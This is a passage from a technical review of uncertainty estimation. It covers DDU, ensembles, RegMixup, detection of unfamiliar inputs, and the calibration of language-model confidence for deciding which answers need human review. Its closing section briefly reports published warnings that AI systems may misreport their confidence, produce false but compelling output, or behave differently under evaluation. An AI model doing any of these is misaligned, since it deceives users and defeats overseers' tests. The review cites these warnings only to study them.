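DDU roughly matches the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation. The one large gap, eight points on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, depends on the network and nearly disappears with DenseNet-121, where DDU scored 88.44% and the ensemble 88.36%. The ensemble remained more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 82.79% compared with 80.98% for DDU, and had a lower ECE.

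For models trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of feature density from 78.13% to 83.13% when the unfamiliar inputs came from Tiny-ImageNet, but made no difference when they came from SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues suggested that the residual connections, which the Wide-ResNet has with or without spectral normalisation, may matter more.

ImageNet-O is a harder test. It contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, selected because a standard classifier labelled them with high confidence. In both versions of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues reported that DDU did better than a three-network ensemble with ResNet-50 but worse with VGG-16. In the January 2022 version, DDU with ResNet-50 had an AUROC of only 59.44%, against 55.46% for the ensemble's better score and 50.65% for softmax entropy, which is close to guessing. With VGG-16, DDU had 51.73% and the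 ensemble 56.56%. The 2023 conference version gives higher figures for the same comparisons: 71.29% for DDU against 62.43% for the ensemble with ResNet-50, and 54.32% against 60.56% with VGG-16. Accuracy and ECE are identical in the two versions, so probably the networks are the same and the detection test changed.

### Choosing images to label and segmenting scenes

The distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs matters most in *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which images a person should label next, because extra labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added the five most uncertain ones at each step. On ordinary handwritten digits, the network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels when DDU selected the images and 245 when softmax entropy did. A three-network ensemble needed 155 with mutual information and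 185 with predictive entropy.

They then filled the pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while accuracy with softmax entropy peaked at about 50%. SNGP, DUQ and the ensemble scored by predictive entropy also did worse than DDU. Only the ensemble scored by mutual information performed about as well. This result is the strongest practical evidence for separating the two uncertainties, although few real datasets are as ambiguous as this pool.

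The 2023 version added semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, about the same as the plain network. A three-network ensemble took 876 milliseconds, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, took 1,577. DDU also scored highest on three measures of whether pixels with low uncertainty were right and pixels with high uncertainty were wrong. In one image, the network misclassified a large patch. Feature density was low across the whole patch, while softmax entropy was high only along its edges.

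### The objection that density does not predict errors

An input can be unlike the training data and still be easy to classify. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether single-network methods, including DDU, could predict a network's errors as its inputs gradually changed. They used photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and simulated driving scenes (CARLA-C) in which the sun set and the rain grew heavier. They described the problem they found as poor calibration, but they measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. They could not compute ECE because feature density is not a probability. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

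| Test | Softmax entropy | DDU | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 78.2 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 76.2 | 63.5 | 78.8 | 82.4 |
| Cityscapes street scenes, corrupted | 81.5 | 73.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| CARLA-C driving scenes | 85.4 | 46.7 | 85.3 | 86.3 |

DDU did worse than plain softmax entropy on all four tests, and on the driving scenes it did worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues attributed this to DDU's use of density, which ignores the network's prediction. SNGP, which derives its uncertainty from the prediction, did much better. They also varied how strictly each method preserved distances and tested the networks on rotated digits. For DDU, strictness correlated only weakly with the ability to predict errors, at −0.30. They suspected that pixel-by-pixel distance, on which spectral normalisation relies, is not very meaningful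 for images.

These figures cover only half of DDU, because Postels and colleagues scored it by density alone, but the full procedure uses softmax entropy when density is high. The entropy step helps less under a strong shift. If most images have low density, a user following the procedure disregards the softmax output, even for the many images that the network still classifies correctly. The 2023 version of the DDU paper does not address these results. Its segmentation test compares uncertainty with correctness, but on ordinary photographs, not shifted ones.

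Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found that DDU was the worst at telling mildly corrupted photographs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 67.5%, even though detecting shifted images is DDU's own task. They started from pretrained networks and trained each method for another 50 epochs, so spectral normalisation did not shape the features from the beginning as it did in the original experiments.

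The same benchmark also raises doubts about the ensemble formula. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method that produces both, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the data could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They recommended combining separate scores for the two kinds of uncertainty. DDU does this, but their best example paired softmax output with the Mahalanobis distance, an older feature-distance score. The correlation between those two scores was only 0.15.

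### RegMixup: training entropy to rise away from the data

RegMixup, which adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary one, leaves softmax entropy as the detection score and trains the network so that entropy is higher on unusual images. For each training image xᵢ and a randomly chosen second image xⱼ, Pinto and colleagues minimised

cross-entropy on xᵢ + η × cross-entropy on λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

where λ sets the proportions in which the images and their labels are blended, and η is usually 1. Mixup alone works best when λ is close to 0 or 1, so that one image dominates. Once the first term is there to preserve accuracy on clean images, the best λ is close to 0.5. The blends then look like neither original, and the network learns to divide its probability between the two classes.

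RegMixup raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.14% to 97.46%. On corrupted images, it raised accuracy from 76.60% to 83.13%, compared with 78.32% for a five-network ensemble. The gains in detecting unfamiliar inputs varied more. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on detecting SVHN images, AUROC was 79.68% with ordinary training, 89.32% with RegMixup and 85.07% with the ensemble. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was 96.00% with ordinary training, 96.72% with RegMixup and 97.53% with the ensemble. On ImageNet-O, RegMixup's AUROC was only 57.05%. Training took about one and a half times as long as usual, but the trained network needed no extra computation.

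These numbers are not directly comparable with DDU's, since the ordinary networks in the two papers differ by more than a point on the same test. The two methods also suit different uses. RegMixup gives unfamiliar and ambiguous images the same kind of output, which is acceptable if a person will check both but a disadvantage in active learning, where only the unfamiliar images are worth labelling.

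### Large pretrained models

Engineers now often start from a large pretrained model and cannot change how it was trained, which rules out the first step of DDU. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested how well feature distance works without that step on 44 ImageNet models. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which resembles DDU's density but assumes that the features of every class have the same spread. Results varied widely, and more accurate classifiers were not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a SwinV2 model with 87.1% accuracy wrongly accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar ones, while a Vision Transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3%.

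Müller and Hein traced the failures to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more than a Gaussian distribution would allow. Rescaling every vector to length one consistently improved detection and reduced the best model's error to 18.4%. They also noted that attempts to apply Gaussian mixtures like DDU's to ready-made ImageNet models had so far failed.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found a different problem with ensembles, which is that their measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the networks get larger. Kirsch, a joint first author of the DDU paper, proposed that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. He recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large models into differing parts.

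Researchers still use DDU for comparison. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) includes it among the methods for deciding when a text classifier should withhold a diagnosis, and *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) includes DDU and DUQ in a software toolkit. In its ImageNet benchmark, an ordinary single network was hard to beat at deciding which predictions to withhold, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting very unfamiliar images.

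### Whether a classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot solve the problem, because a classifier learns whatever separates its own classes and training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a ResNet on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated familiar images from dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

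To find the limit for any score based on features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a difficult set. Larger models reduced this error, but slowly. Fitting the familiar data better did not necessarily help. When they deliberately made a Gaussian model of ImageNet features less accurate, detection improved. A density model estimates how common an input is among familiar data, but detection also depends on how common it is among unfamiliar data, about which the model has no information.

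They make a related objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data on cats and dogs, uncertainty about the correct weights would vanish, but a photograph of an aeroplane would still be unfamiliar to the model. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, which represents uncertainty about that layer's weights, detection got worse as the training set grew.

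Their feature tests used standard networks, so the results do not directly evaluate DDU's remedy for feature collapse. Spectral normalisation might keep dogs and cats further apart, but it would also preserve differences that do not matter, such as those between two hospitals' scanners. Li and colleagues point out that in such cases users may want the network to work on the new scans instead of flagging them. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers, a popular way to improve detection, reduced its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.

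## Confidence in language models and decisions about deployment

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its confidence is the probability of the class it picked. A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. In an example from Lamb and colleagues, a model has to name the master of Launcelot Gobbo, a servant in a Shakespeare play. It may correctly write "Shylock" or "Shylock in Merchant of Venice". Each wording has its own probability, and neither probability is the model's confidence that the master is Shylock.

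### Reading confidence from text

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence in an answer from its token probabilities. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted confidence of about 0.71. This number measures how predictable the wording was, so a true statement in unusual words can score low.

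A user can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80% sure", or judge its confidence from hedging words such as "probably". The user can also sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree, but this takes more computation.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Users and automated agents normally see only the text, so they rely on the confidence expressed there, either as a number or through hedging. Accuracy is also harder to define for text than for images. A program can compare a short answer with a reference or run tests on code, but a summary can be partly right, and researchers have not agreed on what calibration means in that case.

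### Which measure works best

Tao and colleagues compared three of these measures on 80 models, using MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. They used a single prompt to ask each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedging language if it was uncertain, so all three measures came from the same response. To score the hedging, they deleted the stated number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the remaining text sounded.

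Averaged over the models, hedging did best, by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. The average hides large differences between models, as these examples show (all figures in percent):

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: tokens | ECE: hedging | AUROC: number | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 34.1 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8 | 66.3 | 57.9 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 |
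| Qwen3-32B | 69.7 | 22.8 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 74.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 84.6 | 5.5 | n/a | 9.4 | 77.6 | n/a | 74.1 |

Hedging has a large lead on the weak models and little or none on the strong ones. Tao and colleagues found that small models had a high AUROC partly because they often ignored the instructions. The judge gave such responses low confidence, and many of them were wrong, so the score was partly detecting failures to follow instructions.

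When confidence was measured from a model's hedging, calibration error (ECE) and how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers (AUROC) were almost uncorrelated across models. A developer who picks the best-calibrated model may therefore get one whose hedging is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. AUROC was more than 10% higher on subjects such as mathematics and physics than on subjects such as law and history.

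Counting agreement among ten extra samples did better than any single-response measure on Qwen3-32B, with an ECE of 8.2% and an AUROC of 81.7%. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) also found agreement the most reliable measure when they tested 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. The confidence scores that instruction-tuned models gave clustered around a few high values and had no meaningful relation to accuracy.

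The 80-model study has several limitations. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of the responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score. They acknowledged checking the judge only in a small experiment on whether it ranked phrases such as "highly likely" and "doubtful" in a sensible order. Newer models have superseded all 80, so the rankings are out of date. The questions were multiple-choice, so the study did not test free-text answers.

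In September 2025, Tao and colleagues addressed two of these gaps by using human ratings of hedged sentences and open questions. Judges based on GPT models differed from the average human rating by 14 to 20 points out of 100 (root mean square), while a small model trained on human ratings differed by about 7. The ratings may understate how much readers differ, because the team kept only 12,762 of 50,000, discarding those far from the average for the intended level of confidence.

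Most models, including GPT-5, hedged poorly when they received only the question. On a set of real search queries, GPT-5-mini's hedging had an AUROC of 54.3%, close to chance. Instructing the model to hedge when uncertain raised this to 60.2%, and asking for a numerical confidence score instead gave 73.9%. But the scores were less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 32.2%, compared with 21.1% for the instructed hedging. The advantage of hedging in the larger study therefore does not hold for every task.

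### How training changes a model's confidence

In the May 2025 study, Tao and colleagues found that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved ECE and AUROC in the Qwen3 models. Letting the models reason at length before answering also helped, and cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

By contrast, Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, pushed nearly all of the probability onto one answer option, which made token probabilities less useful as a measure of confidence. The difference may come from the prompts. Müller and colleagues chose a prompt that raw models could follow, whereas the prompt in the 80-model study required a strict format and explicit hedging, which is hard for a model without instruction tuning. Müller and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced the problem in the DeepSeek-R1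 and Qwen3 families but not in gpt-oss or Magistral. The closest comparison in the 80-model study came from the Qwen3 family.

The main concern in 2026 is reinforcement learning, the standard way to train reasoning models. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, argues that a reward based only on correctness harms calibration because it does not penalise guessing. A wrong guess receives the same reward as admitting ignorance, and a lucky guess receives a higher one.

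In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about token probabilities. Training maximizes the total probability of all correct responses to a question. A model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on a single correct response, and it earns no extra reward for spreading that probability across several. It may then be just as certain of a wrong answer to a similar new question.

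They then trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table shows the results over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 79.6 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4 | 24.8 | 36.2 | 74.9 |
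| Stated number, before | 46.4 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 60.9 |
| Stated number, after | 57.4 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 53.2 |

ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence, so calibration improved by the usual measure. Ma and colleagues attribute these falls to rising accuracy, and base their claim of damage on the overconfidence column, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Under their formula, overconfidence cannot exceed ECE, but for token probabilities it does both before and after training, so they probably averaged over only the overconfident answers. For stated confidence, overconfidence fell. Training consistently damaged AUROC, as both measures became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

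This is compatible with the benefit of reasoning modes in the 80-model study. That study tested the effect of having a finished model write out its reasoning, while Ma and colleagues tested the effect of further training. Neither result shows how a commercial reasoning model, which combines the two, will behave.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model state a confidence and subtracts a Brier penalty from its reward, equal to the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.40 when it always states 1.0 and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it always states 0.6. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this method lowered ECE to 13.9%, but accuracy was only 56.5%. Their own method, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, reached an ECE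 of 12.8% and an accuracy of 60.8%.

More recent work still treats the problem as open. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning as systematically overconfident, and *RL-ARC* (2026) states that such training tends to reinforce overconfidence. Each proposes another way to add confidence to the training objective.

### One temperature for many wordings

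Lamb and colleagues left the model's weights alone and asked whether temperature scaling, the standard correction for image classifiers, also works for meanings. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit one temperature on questions with known answers, by minimising cross-entropy on the tokens.
2. Sample ten answers to a new question at that temperature.
3. Group the answers that mean the same, using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another. In the simplest version, a group's confidence is its share of the samples.

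If seven of the ten answers name Shylock in some form, the confidence in Shylock is 0.7. Lamb and colleagues also tested six other formulas, most of which use the token probabilities. Earlier work had fixed the temperature at 0.5 or 1. Temperature controls how varied the samples are, and therefore how large each group is. It can also change which group is largest, so temperature scaling can change the answer here, which it never does in an image classifier.

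Lamb and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on short factual questions. Fitting the temperature improved calibration on the two question sets where models answered from memory. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, the models were already well calibrated and the gain was mainly in discrimination. To measure discrimination, they grouped each question's sampled answers by meaning and scored the question by the entropy over the groups, which is high when the samples are spread over many meanings. With Qwen-2.5-7B and the simplest formula, the AUROC of this score on SQuAD was 56.9% at a temperature of 1, 66.6% at 0.5 and 78.0% at the fitted value. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the figures were 76.6%, 83.4% and 85.3%.

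A more flexible method, which predicts a separate temperature for every token, reached only 57.9% on SQuAD. Lamb and colleagues explain that this method can lower its loss by fitting meaningless filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, with a single temperature often beating methods that fit thousands of parameters. However, the per-token method did slightly better than the single fitted temperature on one set of search queries with one of the formulas.

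The method needs access to the model's logits for fitting, and ten samples per question. It also relies on answers being either right or wrong, so it does not yet extend to summaries or other long texts.

### Putting calibrated confidence back into words

A corrected probability does not help a reader who sees only the original, confident sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, including Torr, 2026) therefore presents a method for rewriting the sentence. The method starts from a confidence estimate, which can come from hedging, token probabilities or agreement among samples, and represents it as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. When the estimate comes from hedging, the mean is how confident the text sounds on average, and the *concentration* is how closely readers agree about that.

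The next step corrects the mean μ with a formula fitted on questions with known answers:

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) = log(μ / (1 − μ)), σ is its inverse, and w and b are the two fitted numbers. The program then compares the corrected distribution with a list of hedging expressions, each stored with a distribution of how confident it sounds, and retrieves the five closest matches. A language model uses them to rewrite the answer. If an answer sounds 95% certain but the corrected figure is 60%, the new version contains a phrase that readers take to mean about 60%.

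Besides ECE, Yeh and colleagues measured *faithfulness*, based on how far a reader's belief would have to move on learning whether the answer was right:

FD = (α + β) × KL(S* ‖ S)

S is the Beta distribution before the reader learns the outcome, S* is the distribution afterward, and α + β is the concentration. A lower FD is better. FD was 2.93 for one group of wrong answers that sounded confident to all the simulated readers, and 0.49 for another group of wrong answers that sounded fairly confident but with little agreement among readers.

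Rewriting cut FD by up to 66% and ECE by up to 58% when confidence was based on agreement among 20 samples. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice set, it cut FD by 21.6% with that measure and by only 11.4% with hedging, where results varied so much between models that some may have got worse. These reductions are relative to plain answers to a prompt that did not ask for hedging, although the method also beat simply telling the model to hedge.

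Three small language models served as the readers in these tests. They both rated the phrases in the list and scored the rewritten answers, so some of the improvement may reflect the models' own consistency. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against the human ratings from the September 2025 study, but did not test whether people make better decisions with the rewritten answers.

### Using confidence to decide which answers to check

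A deployed system can use confidence to withhold an answer, refer a case to a person, or warn the user. Agents that carry out tasks can also use it to decide whether to act or ask first. Each of these decisions needs a confidence threshold, which calibration helps to set. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human check that would catch it, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. The threshold should then be 0.9, provided that answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time.

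Calibration alone doesn't make a threshold useful. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, the system must either refer every answer or accept a 20% error rate.

Now suppose the model gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.95, of which 760 are right, and 200 answers a confidence of 0.2, of which 40 are right. Accuracy and calibration are the same as before, but AUROC is now 87.5% instead of 50%. If the 200 low-confidence answers are referred to a person, the 800 automatic answers contain 40 errors, so their error rate is 5%, compared with 20% for the full set. The person has to check 200 answers, 40 of which were already right.

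This benefit lasts only as long as the inputs stay similar. If users begin to ask different questions and accuracy in the confident group falls to 80%, 160 of the 800 automatic answers will be wrong, and the error rate returns to 20%. The confidence is still 0.95 and the system still refers 200 cases, so its output gives no warning. Someone has to keep checking a sample of the accepted answers to notice the change. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs might help, but DDU's density score predicted errors badly when driving scenes changed.

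Errors can also accumulate. If all ten steps of a task must succeed, and each independently has a 95% chance, an agent will complete the task about 60% of the time. If the agent estimates each step's chance at 99%, it will expect to complete it about 90% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that an overconfident mistake in one component passes directly into the next, and that measuring calibration on the final answer misses mistakes in the reasoning. Standard measures also miss harmful actions that a model takes very rarely.

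Engineers can't rely on developers to supply calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for them in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

### Safety claims and their limits

Torr and his co-authors present their language-model research as a contribution to safe or trustworthy use. Tao and colleagues call robust uncertainty estimates "essential for ensuring the safe and trustworthy deployment of LLMs" and describe selective answering and user warnings as "a practical pathway" to safer systems. Yeh and colleagues call reliable confidence estimates "fundamental to the trustworthy deployment of large language models". Lamb and colleagues make a more modest claim, referring to "reliable semantic uncertainty quantification" but not to safety.

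These statements explain why the work matters, but the experiments do not test them. All the results come from benchmark questions with known answers, and none of the papers measured whether a deployed system caused less harm. Lamb and colleagues came closest when they withheld the least confident answers and found that accuracy on the rest generally rose faster with a fitted temperature.

Torr also wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) with 24 co-authors, and *Science* published it in 2024. The paper lists robustness among the problems that need research breakthroughs, because "AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations". It adds that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. It lists oversight and honesty as a separate problem, since more capable systems can exploit weaknesses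 in testing, for example by producing false but compelling output.

Calibration research mostly addresses honest error, where a model's confidence should be low because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Misreporting is a different problem, in which a model's internal state may distinguish true answers from false ones while its text, including any stated confidence or hedge, conveys something else. A correction fitted on past answers can remove a consistent bias whatever its cause, because it compares only confidence and accuracy. It can't remove a bias that appears only outside the test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave differently when under evaluation.
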